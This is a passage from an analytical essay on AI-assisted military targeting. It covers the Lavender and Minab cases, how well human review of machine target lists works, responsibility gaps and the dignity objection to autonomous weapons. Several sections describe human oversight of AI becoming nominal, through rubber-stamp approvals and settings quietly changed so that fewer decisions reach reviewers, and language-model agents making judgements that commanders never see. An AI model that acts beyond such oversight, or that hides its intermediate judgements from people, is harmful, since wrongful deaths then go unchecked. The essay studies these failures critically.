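Operators of weapons like these decide about one object at a time, but staff who review lists of targets must handle a large volume. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to pick out suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, that a sample check had found an error rate of about 10%, and that the army had nevertheless approved its output for wide use early in the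 war. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to make sure that the person was a man. One officer, whom Hill and Gerras (2026) quote, said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions of international law and the military's own directives. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They cite a Washington Post investigation and attribute the outcome to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept.

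Both accounts could be partly true if some officers took 20 seconds while the rules required more. Several officers gave detailed statements, but they did so anonymously. The military's statement mainly describes what analysts are supposed to do. Records of how long reviews lasted and how many targets reviewers rejected would settle much of the dispute, but neither side has published any.

The table uses the reported figures to estimate the effect of review when a system nominates 1,000 people and 100 of the nominations are wrong. It compares a quick review that catches 10% of the errors with a thorough one that catches 70%. Both rates are assumptions, and the calculation also assumes that reviewers never reject a correct nomination.

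| | 20 seconds per target, 10% of errors caught | 10 minutes per target, 70% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |
| Errors caught | 10 | 70 |
| Errors left | 90 | 30 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 9.1% | 3.2% |

The quick review lowers the error rate only from 10% to 9.1%, yet the army can truthfully say that a person approved every target. The thorough review takes 161 more hours and catches 60 more errors, or one for every 2.7 extra hours, but still leaves 30 people wrongly on the list. Twenty-one reviewers could finish this review in an eight-hour shift, so for strikes that can wait a day, the shortage of time is largely induced, as Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini would put it.

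### The school in Minab

Review also fails when the reviewer and the list rely on the same outdated information. This seems to have happened in Minab, in southern Iran, where an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war.

Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175, a figure that Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* attributes to Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* gives 168. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab announced a final count of 156, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Bloomberg reported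 slightly more children, at least 123. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but he is an Iranian official, and Amnesty was still asking Iran to admit independent monitors when it published its figure.

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to a visual investigation in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according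 to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

No public evidence shows that AI selected the school. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and an old target list. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, intelligence and other data so that staff can plan strikes in a single program. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but this doesn't show whether the school was one of them.

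Bloomberg's September reporting suggests that AI played a less direct role. Hindustan Times' summary, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy reliance on AI all contributed. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools that look for such inconsistencies.

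If the officials are right, Minab is an error of omission. The software may have worked as designed, while the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or a program had already checked. This is compatible with Albergotti's account, because people can compile a bad list and also rely too much on a program to catch its errors. The officials also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average.

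All of this comes from unnamed people describing a document that the public hasn't seen. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way, while others told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months. On 22 November, 72news.ru, a Russian regional news site relaying The Atlantic, reported that the US government had still not named the causes. A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding concerns the attack as a whole and doesn't establish what part AI played.

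### Is human control an illusion at machine speed?

Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think that failures of this kind follow from putting people into very fast systems. In their War Room essay, they compare the supervisor to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, she hides chocolates in her hat and blouse. Her boss sees no unwrapped chocolates, concludes that all is well and orders the belt sped up further.

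They argue that more sensors and more uncrewed weapons will produce more decisions, and more complicated ones, than people can handle. Bottlenecks will then form, and delays will spread through the system because each late decision makes the next one more outdated. Officers who cannot slow the flow of decisions and will not give up will improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the machine proposes, or quietly change its settings so that fewer decisions reach them. They expect the army to go on claiming that it has a human in the loop, although in practice the human will be at best on the loop.

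Hill and Gerras conclude that autonomous weapons are probably inevitable. They suggest that an AI built to weigh the risks to people could make more compassionate choices than a person relying on a system built only to give advice. They also mention research in which people judged job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. If reviewers see targets the same way, software could make killing easier to approve, though a study of job applicants is weak evidence of this.

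The essay's description of overloaded reviewers is convincing and fits what the Lavender officers said about their work. Oliverio reports that witnesses at the September hearing in Washington also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. But the essay doesn't provide the evidence needed to conclude that machines should decide alone because people review badly under pressure. In the example above, removing the reviewers would leave all 100 errors on the list, compared with 90 after a rushed review and 30 after a careful one. Removing them makes sense only if the delay would do more harm than those errors, as it may when a missile is seconds from a ship. Commanders can usually give reviewers more time to check a list of people or buildings.

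Bundling many approvals into one command is also less harmful when the officer knows the targets. A ship's officer who approves eight interceptors this way knows what all eight will hit, while an officer who approves a thousand names knows almost nothing about any of them.

### What makes review work better

Training seems to help, though the evidence is indirect. The cadets in the West Point experiment followed advice nearly twice as often when they read that its source had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automated weapons need operators with more expertise, because routine drills don't prepare a crew to recognise the rare case in which the computer is wrong. An army that automates to save on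 training therefore also makes its operators less able to catch the computer's mistakes.

More time helps people catch mistakes if they use it to think. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) asked people to predict students' results with the help of an AI model. Participants were more likely to disagree with the model when it was wrong if they had 25 seconds rather than 10. A target file takes far longer to read than a student's record, so the direction of the effect is more useful here than the exact times.

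Screen design can encourage or discourage checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

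Horowitz and Kahn's participants also had to answer before any advice arrived, which may be one reason so few of the cadets made mistakes. A reviewer who opens a list of nominations sees the machine's answer first. This wastes the reviewer's ability, because analysts may notice things the software misses. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and less than 30% in bad conditions, while human analysts identified 84%. Newer versions may do better, but an analyst who only confirms Maven's labels adds much less than one who looks at the image first.

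Independent judgement also requires independent information. In the Minab case, a second reviewer using the same database would probably have approved the school as a target again, however careful or well rested. To catch the mistake, somebody had to look at a recent image, search for the school's name or find the note from 2019. A review procedure could require reviewers to check at least one recent source not used in the original nomination, and to treat missing or old data as a reason to stop.

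Armies could also measure how often their reviewers catch mistakes. Airports add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many threats they miss. A targeting staff could mix 50 target nominations it knows are wrong into a batch of 1,000, with a safeguard to prevent any of them from leading to an attack. If the reviewers rejected 35 of the 50, their catch rate would be 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish careful review from automatic approval, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

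## Who answers when a machine chose the wrong target?

Even careful reviewers miss some of a machine's errors. If a missed error kills people, somebody has to explain the deaths, compensate the families and perhaps stand trial. When a soldier shoots the wrong person, investigators start with the soldier. Some philosophers argue that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. They call this a responsibility gap and consider it a reason not to use such weapons.

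### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. We hold people responsible for what they control, and he takes control to mean knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. An owner who burns down the house with a candle is to blame because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes, since no owner could expect that.

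Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the terrain, records how hard it was to cross and uses these records to choose its route. Suppose it drives into a hole although the operator gave no wrong command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so a mistake doesn't prove that anyone built it badly.

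Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. With the condition about control spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths it typically causes.
2. People can fairly answer only for outcomes that they could control and foresee.
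3. Nobody who builds, orders or operates a sufficiently autonomous weapon can control or foresee which targets it chooses.
4. The weapon itself cannot answer for anything.
5. Therefore, nobody can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
6. Therefore, armies may not use it.

Sparrow defends premise 1 by saying that we treat enemies "like vermin" if nobody takes responsibility for killing them. Relatives have a right to know who killed someone and why, and courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute.

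To defend premise 3, he has to rule out several candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the weapon learns, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Much the same applies to the manufacturer, unless it was negligent or hid a defect. An operator who only switches the weapon on has no more control than the commander who ordered its use.

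The commander is the strongest candidate for responsibility. Artillery shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who ordered the fire answers for it. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons of his time. But the artillery officer chose the target, and Sparrow thinks blaming the commander becomes unfair once the weapon really makes that choice.

To support premise 4, he argues that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires the ability to suffer. A machine that could suffer in a morally serious way would be a person, so sending such machines to war in place of soldiers would still mean sending people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that states discussing these weapons at the United Nations have affirmed the same premise, that accountability cannot pass to machines.

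Sparrow's argument has two weak points. First, armies can freeze a weapon's software after testing so that it stops learning. The weapon's makers still can't predict each choice, but they can estimate how often it goes wrong. Second, Sparrow's list of who might be held responsible leaves out the state, which the law treats differently from individuals.

### A lawful launch that hits an ambulance

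A hypothetical case shows how the law would apply. An officer launches a loitering weapon to destroy an air-defence radar. The weapon circles over an area until it finds a target. Staff have confirmed the radar's position, checked for hospitals nearby and limited the search to four square kilometres and 30 minutes. In tests, the weapon hit the wrong object in one attack out of 200. The launch is lawful. Then the radar crew switch off the radar and drive away, and the weapon's software mistakes an ambulance with aerials on its roof for the radar vehicle. Three people die. The weapon has no radio link, so nobody could have stopped it.

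Whether the officer committed a war crime depends largely on their state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires *intent* and knowledge. People intend a result if they aim for it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A risk of one in 200 is far too low to meet this standard. A lower standard, *recklessness*, covers people who knowingly take an unreasonable risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but most lawyers think the ICC's general rule excludes it. Even a court that accepted it would probably acquit this officer, who took a small risk for a real military purpose and did what was feasible to reduce it.

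*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It covers people who never touched the weapon, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. The weapon can't commit one because it has no intent, and the officer hasn't committed one either, so the officer's superior had no crime to prevent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes that the doctrine makes the lack of accountability worse. It adds that commanders can deny knowing what a system did because time passes between the authorisation and the attack.

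*State responsibility* does not require a guilty individual. A state is responsible for a breach of its international obligations if the conduct counts as its own. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, whatever a state organ such as the army does is the state's conduct. As *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out, it therefore makes no difference who or what carried out the attack. But there must still be a breach, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction. If it doesn't, and the army took all feasible precautions, the state may owe the victims' families nothing.

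The outcome changes with what the investigators find:

| Finding | War crime by the officer | Command responsibility of the superior | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone took proper care | No | No, because no subordinate committed a crime | Disputed |
| The officer knew that the weapon had already hit two ambulances that week | Possible if recklessness is enough; difficult at the ICC | Only if the officer committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known and did nothing | Very likely, for failing to take precautions |
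| The officer used the weapon in order to hit ambulances | Yes | Yes, if the superior knew or should have known and did nothing | Yes |
| The manufacturer hid bad test results | No | No | Possible, if the army's own checks were inadequate; national law may also reach the manufacturer |

The first row is a real gap, but the weapon's autonomy is not its main cause. If a careful pilot had mistaken the ambulance for the radar vehicle, the results of the three tests would probably have been the same. But investigators could question the pilot about the decision to fire, whereas with the weapon they have to examine the launch, the testing and the design.

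States can also pay compensation without anyone being guilty of a crime. In 1996, nearly eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families 61.8 million dollars without admitting legal responsibility. It did so only after Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice, and most families have no government able to bring such a case for them. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for harm by autonomous weapons when no individual has the intent that a crime requires.

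### Commanders who deploy what they cannot predict

A commander who cannot predict what an autonomous weapon will do usually knows that they cannot predict it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) uses this point against premise 3. It argues that the commander had enough control and foresight to be morally blamed, because they were free not to activate the weapon and could foresee that it would sometimes make errors.

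*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion from one of Sparrow's own comparisons. Sparrow had argued that nobody is responsible for killings by child soldiers, because their commanders don't control their choices and the children are too young to answer for them. Simpson and Müller instead hold Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and his lieutenants responsible for the killings by the children they abducted and armed. It is at least negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is almost competent to do it, just as a person who lets a learner driver take a car out alone isn't excused because the learner can almost drive.

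This is a good answer to Sparrow's example, because no officer should launch a weapon that might decide to bomb prisoners. It is less convincing for the ambulance, because Kony could expect unjust killings, whereas our officer could foresee only a one-in-200 chance of a mistake from a weapon that had passed its tests.

Blame should depend on that risk. Suppose two officers launch identical weapons in identical conditions, and only one weapon hits an ambulance. Both officers deserve blame if the risk was unreasonable, and neither does if it was reasonable. The reply therefore defeats premise 3 for careless launches, but no one is to blame when a careful launch hits the wrong target.

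### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Critics can also reject premise 1, accepting that some deaths have no culprit but denying that this makes the weapon wrong. Matthias himself describes an ordinary case of a loss with no culprit. A technician on Earth steers a rover through a Martian sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. We don't blame the technician, and society bears the cost.

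Simpson and Müller compare an autonomous weapon to a bridge. The regulator decides how strong the bridge must be, the engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers respect the weight limit. Then a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys the bridge and kills people. If the standard was reasonable, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because building for every conceivable flood would have taken resources from better uses. An autonomous weapon could also have a required level of reliability, for example no more than one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants. If everyone had done their duty, some civilian deaths would be tragic, but nobody would be to blame for them.

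Their conditions are that the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than an army of people would and that the risk is as low as the technology allows. No public field data show whether any weapon that attacks people meets the first condition.

Sparrow anticipated the point about accidents. He accepts that wars have always included deaths that nobody could fairly be held responsible for, but he objects to weapons that typically cause them. The reply therefore works only if such deaths are the exception. If most wrongful deaths result from careless launches, poor testing or hidden defects, somebody is responsible for most of them, and the rest resemble other accidents of war. But if well-tested weapons regularly killed civilians and nobody ever had to answer for it, premise 1 would still be a strong reason not to use them.

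### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reject premise 2. They suggest that a person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does, in return for the prestige of the office that carries this duty. That agreement, rather than control over the weapon, would link the person to the deaths. Government ministers sometimes do something similar when they resign over failures they knew nothing about.

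Strict liability is a related legal tool under which someone must pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Simpson and Müller give the example of a company that sells mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation even if selling the drug is justified.

These arrangements can provide an explanation, an apology, a resignation or money. They don't justify prison, because signing doesn't make an innocent person guilty. Premise 2 is therefore false for compensation and true for criminal punishment. Matthias largely treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. For a well-run army with frozen, tested software, the remaining gap is that nobody deserves punishment, which is also true of many deaths caused by people.

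Having an office-holder who has agreed to take the blame can also do harm. If the public is satisfied when that person resigns, there is less pressure to find out why the weapon failed.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes almost the opposite of a responsibility gap. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

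Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators took an indirect reading to mean there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the accident had begun with a blocked filter in a system that had caused trouble for weeks while managers kept the reactor running.

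Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and didn't recover. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbus aircraft rather than flying by hand. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a crash caused by the handover itself can only be the pilot's failure.

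Elish doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes. Her evidence comes from a few selected accidents and is more about how the public, mostly in the United States, assigns blame than about legal liability.

One of her cases has since ended in court, however. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the woman, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, who according to the police was probably streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver was partly at fault, but she hadn't designed the software or her own job, and nobody else was charged.

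The person nearest the machine does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave cancer patients massive overdoses. By the time the press reported on it, months of inquiry had traced the error to the software, and the technicians were not blamed. Elish expects people to become crumple zones, taking the blame for a system's failure, mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Many mistaken airstrikes are accidents of this kind.

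### How a nominal human can damage accountability

Suppose the weapon that hit the ambulance had a radio link. It sent an operator a blurred picture labelled "radar vehicle" and gave her eight seconds to respond, and she approved the attack. She honestly believed the label, so she probably committed no war crime, and her superior therefore has no crime to answer for either.

But her name is now in the log, so the army can discipline her for operator error, close the inquiry and keep using the weapon. Without her, investigators would have had to ask why the software confuses aerials with radars and who approved it for service. Her approval did little to protect the people in the ambulance, and it made the causes of their deaths easier to ignore.

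The operator is answerable for the attack, but she has very little of the understanding and influence that meaningful human control also requires. An army that checks only whether someone signed off on the attack would consider her oversight sufficient.

The Cipher Brief's essay on machine-speed warfare gives an example from outside AI. Pentagon rules restrict foreign nationals' access to sensitive computer systems. In 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain such systems and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the changes for them. Having an American enter every change satisfied the rule, but the escorts often didn't understand the code well enough to notice a harmful one.

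More time may not help if software prepares everything the person sees. Sparrow worried in 2007 about fighter pilots who rely on icons that a computer has already marked as friend or foe. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) extends the worry to agents built on language models, which can plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. If a radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 mph and a camera shows one moving at 38, such an agent could decide that they are the same vehicle. It could also send a drone for another look, or decide that the evidence is good enough. By the time a commander approves a target, the agent has made many small judgements that the commander never sees.

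Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justify using these agents to combine battlefield data for lethal attacks in the foreseeable future, though she concedes that it is unclear how widely they already do so. Her conclusion seems too broad, because an army could record an agent's steps and have people check the important ones. But a commander who can't reconstruct how the agents came to propose a target would struggle to answer for attacking it.

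### Moving responsibility to developers and officials

An article in The Cipher Brief argues that it makes no sense to hold operators solely responsible if they can't verify a machine's output. It argues for shifting more of the responsibility to the people who decided what the system may do, including developers, testers, senior commanders and the policymakers who approved its use.

The best reason to hold the officials who buy and approve a weapon responsible for its errors is that they can foresee errors that an individual officer cannot. At an error rate of one in 200, an officer who launches ten weapons has about a 95% chance of seeing no mistakes. A defence ministry that buys 1,000 should expect about five if all are used. No one can predict which attacks will go wrong, but the official who approves the weapon can estimate how many will, and can demand a better weapon or forbid its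 use near roads.

These people can also detect a faulty weapon. One destroyed ambulance doesn't show whether the weapon meets its standard, just as one hallucinating patient doesn't show that mefloquine is worse than advertised. If 20 of the 1,000 weapons hit the wrong object, the real error rate is almost certainly higher than the tests indicated. Somebody has to collect the reports of these errors, and a commander at the front sees only a few of them.

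The proposal also has difficulties. Hundreds of people may work on a weapon, and each can blame somebody else. Criminal law won't solve this, because developers rarely intend an unlawful attack. In the United States, suing the manufacturer is hard too. After a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter crash, his father sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court created a defence for military contractors. It protects them from claims about a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

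There is a reasonable case for such a defence, since a company shouldn't pay for a risk that the government knowingly chose. But the government should then answer for that choice, because otherwise moving responsibility away from the operator leaves nobody responsible.

Moving all responsibility from commanders to developers would also be a mistake. The developer doesn't know that an ambulance uses a particular road every evening, but the commander may. Excusing commanders altogether would give them the pretext that Filler warns about. Simpson and Müller offer a better division, in which public authorities answer for setting the required reliability, engineers for meeting it, and commanders for using the weapon only in the conditions for which it was approved. In the ambulance case, investigators could then ask each of them a specific question, though they may sometimes find that everyone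 did their job.

Such a division of responsibility has to exist before the weapon enters service. If the accounts of the strike on the school in Minab are accurate, nobody had clearly given either the targeting staff or Palantir the task of spotting outdated intelligence.

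## Would a human decision still matter if the machine made fewer mistakes?

Clear duties help investigators after a wrongful death, but supporters of autonomous weapons hope to prevent more of these deaths. No public field data show that the weapons do this yet, but suppose that in 1,000 comparable attacks, soldiers killed ten civilians by mistake and the machine killed four. An army that kept using soldiers would need a reason that justified the six additional deaths.

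Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, thought a human decision could still matter. Heyns (2017) observes that most discussions ask only whether machines can choose targets as well as people. He expects machines to get better at this, but says we must still ask whether they should decide who dies.

### The dignity argument

In a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, Heyns, its expert on unlawful killings, wrote that it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. If so, no degree of accuracy could justify using them, even against enemy fighters.

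Killing a person requires a reason, and somebody has to weigh that reason against the person's life. Heyns thinks a human being must do this and accept responsibility for each death. He told the Council that taking any life deserves at least some deliberation, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. A machine can sort people into categories such as "fighter", but it doesn't understand what death takes from them, so the people it selects die without anyone having considered whether they should.

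His report compares this with a trial. We let machines judge whether a ball was out, but not whether a defendant is guilty, and legal systems are reluctant to try people in their absence. Software might convict fewer innocent people than judges do, but a defendant could still claim a right to be heard by somebody who understands what prison means.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people and states have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force by itself. On his view, a death that no human decided on is arbitrary, however accurate the machine is.

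### Does a shell show more respect?

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, doubts that autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way other weapons don't. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, she points out that critics rarely explain what they mean by dignity. She argues that if it rests on our ability to make our own choices, every weapon that kills people against their will violates it, including missiles that people aim.

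Dignity could also mean a high rank that all humans share, which would make it degrading to be killed by something of lower rank. Pop objects that a deadly virus would then violate human dignity too. Asaro's version avoids this problem because a virus has no duties and nobody has delegated a decision to it.

Artillery is a harder case because gunners shelling a trench usually don't know who is in it. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, most artillery fire violates it. If considering the attack as a whole is enough, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon to a particular stretch of the front also meets the requirement. Heyns cites the ban on landmines in support of his view, but the 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines largely because they kill and maim civilians long after a war, and it does not ban mines designed to destroy vehicles.

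The argument survives this objection only if selecting a target is morally different from hitting whoever happens to be there. A shell lands in a place that a person chose, while an autonomous weapon examines what it finds in that place and attacks some of it. Defenders of the argument must treat this selection as a further decision to kill, which only a being that understands death may make. Critics can reply that the selection spares people whom the shell would have killed.

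The argument also assumes that human decisions involve real consideration. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male shows him little more respect than a machine would.

### What the victims would choose

Villagers near the front might not care about any of this. If we told them that soldiers would kill ten of them by mistake and machines would kill four, most would presumably choose the machines. It seems odd to insist on human decisions to protect the villagers' dignity if more of them would die as a result.

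A defender of the argument could answer that a lower risk doesn't justify everything, and point to a lottery that the philosopher John Harris imagined in 1975. It would pick healthy people at random and kill them, using each person's organs to save several patients. Everyone would have a better chance of a long life, yet most people find the idea abhorrent. But the comparison does little to show that the villagers should accept the higher risk, because the lottery kills people who were in no danger, whereas the villagers face an attack either way.

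So the dignity argument also requires that the claim to a human decision outweigh the lives a machine would save. This is hard to accept if the machine would mistakenly kill four people where humans would kill ten, and easier if it would kill nine. The argument is also stronger for enemy soldiers, who gain nothing from a machine that makes fewer mistakes about civilians. Sharkey (2018) considers the concept of dignity too ambiguous to be the only basis for opposing autonomous weapons and advises opponents to use several kinds of objection. The other objections depend on consequences that a count of mistaken deaths leaves out.

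### Mercy

The law of war usually allows soldiers to shoot an enemy who is running away, because he may fight again tomorrow. George Orwell wrote that during the Spanish Civil War he saw a half-dressed man jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. He said he didn't shoot partly because he was a poor shot and was thinking about getting back to his own lines, but also because the trousers made the man look like a fellow human being instead of a fascist.

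Heyns worried that machines would end such moments. Soldiers can be depraved, he wrote for the United Nations, but they can also show compassion, while a machine built to meet the minimum standard could never rise above it. An army could program some restraint, for example by forbidding its weapons to attack unarmed soldiers who are fleeing. That rule might save more people than soldiers' occasional pity does. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, so the rules would miss cases nobody foresaw, such as the one involving the trousers.

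Taking people out of the decision removes their cruelty as well as their mercy. Heyns acknowledges that robots do not rape, and would not torture anyone unless somebody programmed them to. Mercy is a real reason for a human to decide, but its weight is unknown because nobody knows whether soldiers spare more people out of mercy than they kill out of hatred. Mercy also requires a person who can see the target, as a drone pilot often can but an artillery crew usually can't.

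### Refusing orders

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley ordered his men to shoot villagers they had rounded up. Some refused, but others obeyed. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety.

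If it worked, Arkin's ethical governor would have blocked every shot at those villagers, so a machine using it would have done better than most of the soldiers. But whoever controls the software could rewrite its rules or switch them off, and the change would apply to every copy. When an officer gives a hundred soldiers an unlawful order, each of them might refuse out of conscience, even if many don't.

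A human decision matters most when rulers turn their forces on their own people. Heyns warns in his report that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, adds that the threat of their use alone could frighten people out of protesting.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit and the army balked, the assault never took place, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the Chinese leadership removed him and sent his army in under other officers. He was later imprisoned. Soldiers killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates.

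Refusal worked in Moscow because the plotters couldn't easily replace the people they needed, and failed in Beijing because enough others obeyed. Machines make people who refuse easier to replace. Suppose a ruler needs 5,000 soldiers to clear a city and one in five would refuse. A thousand refusals are hard to hide and may encourage more. If one operator can direct 100 machines, the ruler needs only 50 operators for 5,000 machines, and can expect to find them by asking roughly 63 people.

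This safeguard therefore depends on how many people have to cooperate. A rule that an operator must approve each attack does little to protect it if a few dozen loyal operators are enough. The power to refuse is also dangerous, since soldiers who can disobey a tyrant can also overthrow an elected government. Heyns repeats the observation that robots don't stage coups, which might be an advantage for a fragile democracy.

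### Wars that cost no soldiers

People hesitate to go to war partly because they don't want to die, lose relatives or kill. Heyns' report to the United Nations argues that autonomous weapons weaken all three inhibitions for the side that has them, so governments may use force more readily. Politicians may present machines as an alternative to sending troops, but if voters would never have accepted an invasion, the real alternative was no attack.

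Even if each war killed fewer people, the total could rise if governments fought more wars. If machines reduced civilian deaths in a typical war from 1,000 to 400, but governments fought three wars instead of one, 1,200 civilians would die. These numbers are invented, and the claim that states would go to war more often is a prediction.

Smart bombs and high-altitude bombing also protect the attacker's troops, and few people want armies to give up these methods for that reason. Heyns replies that reducing soldiers' risk differs from removing it, because a conflict in which one side risks only money is closer to one-sided killing than to war. He also fears that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at will attack civilians instead.

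But this argument depends on soldiers being present, whoever makes the decisions. A government that fights with remotely piloted drones risks no pilots either, although a person authorises every strike. Requiring human approval would preserve people's reluctance to kill but would not put any soldiers at risk. Anyone who relies on the political effect of casualties has to defend sending soldiers into danger so that their deaths restrain the government, which is much harder to justify to them and their families.

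### What the decision does to the people who make it

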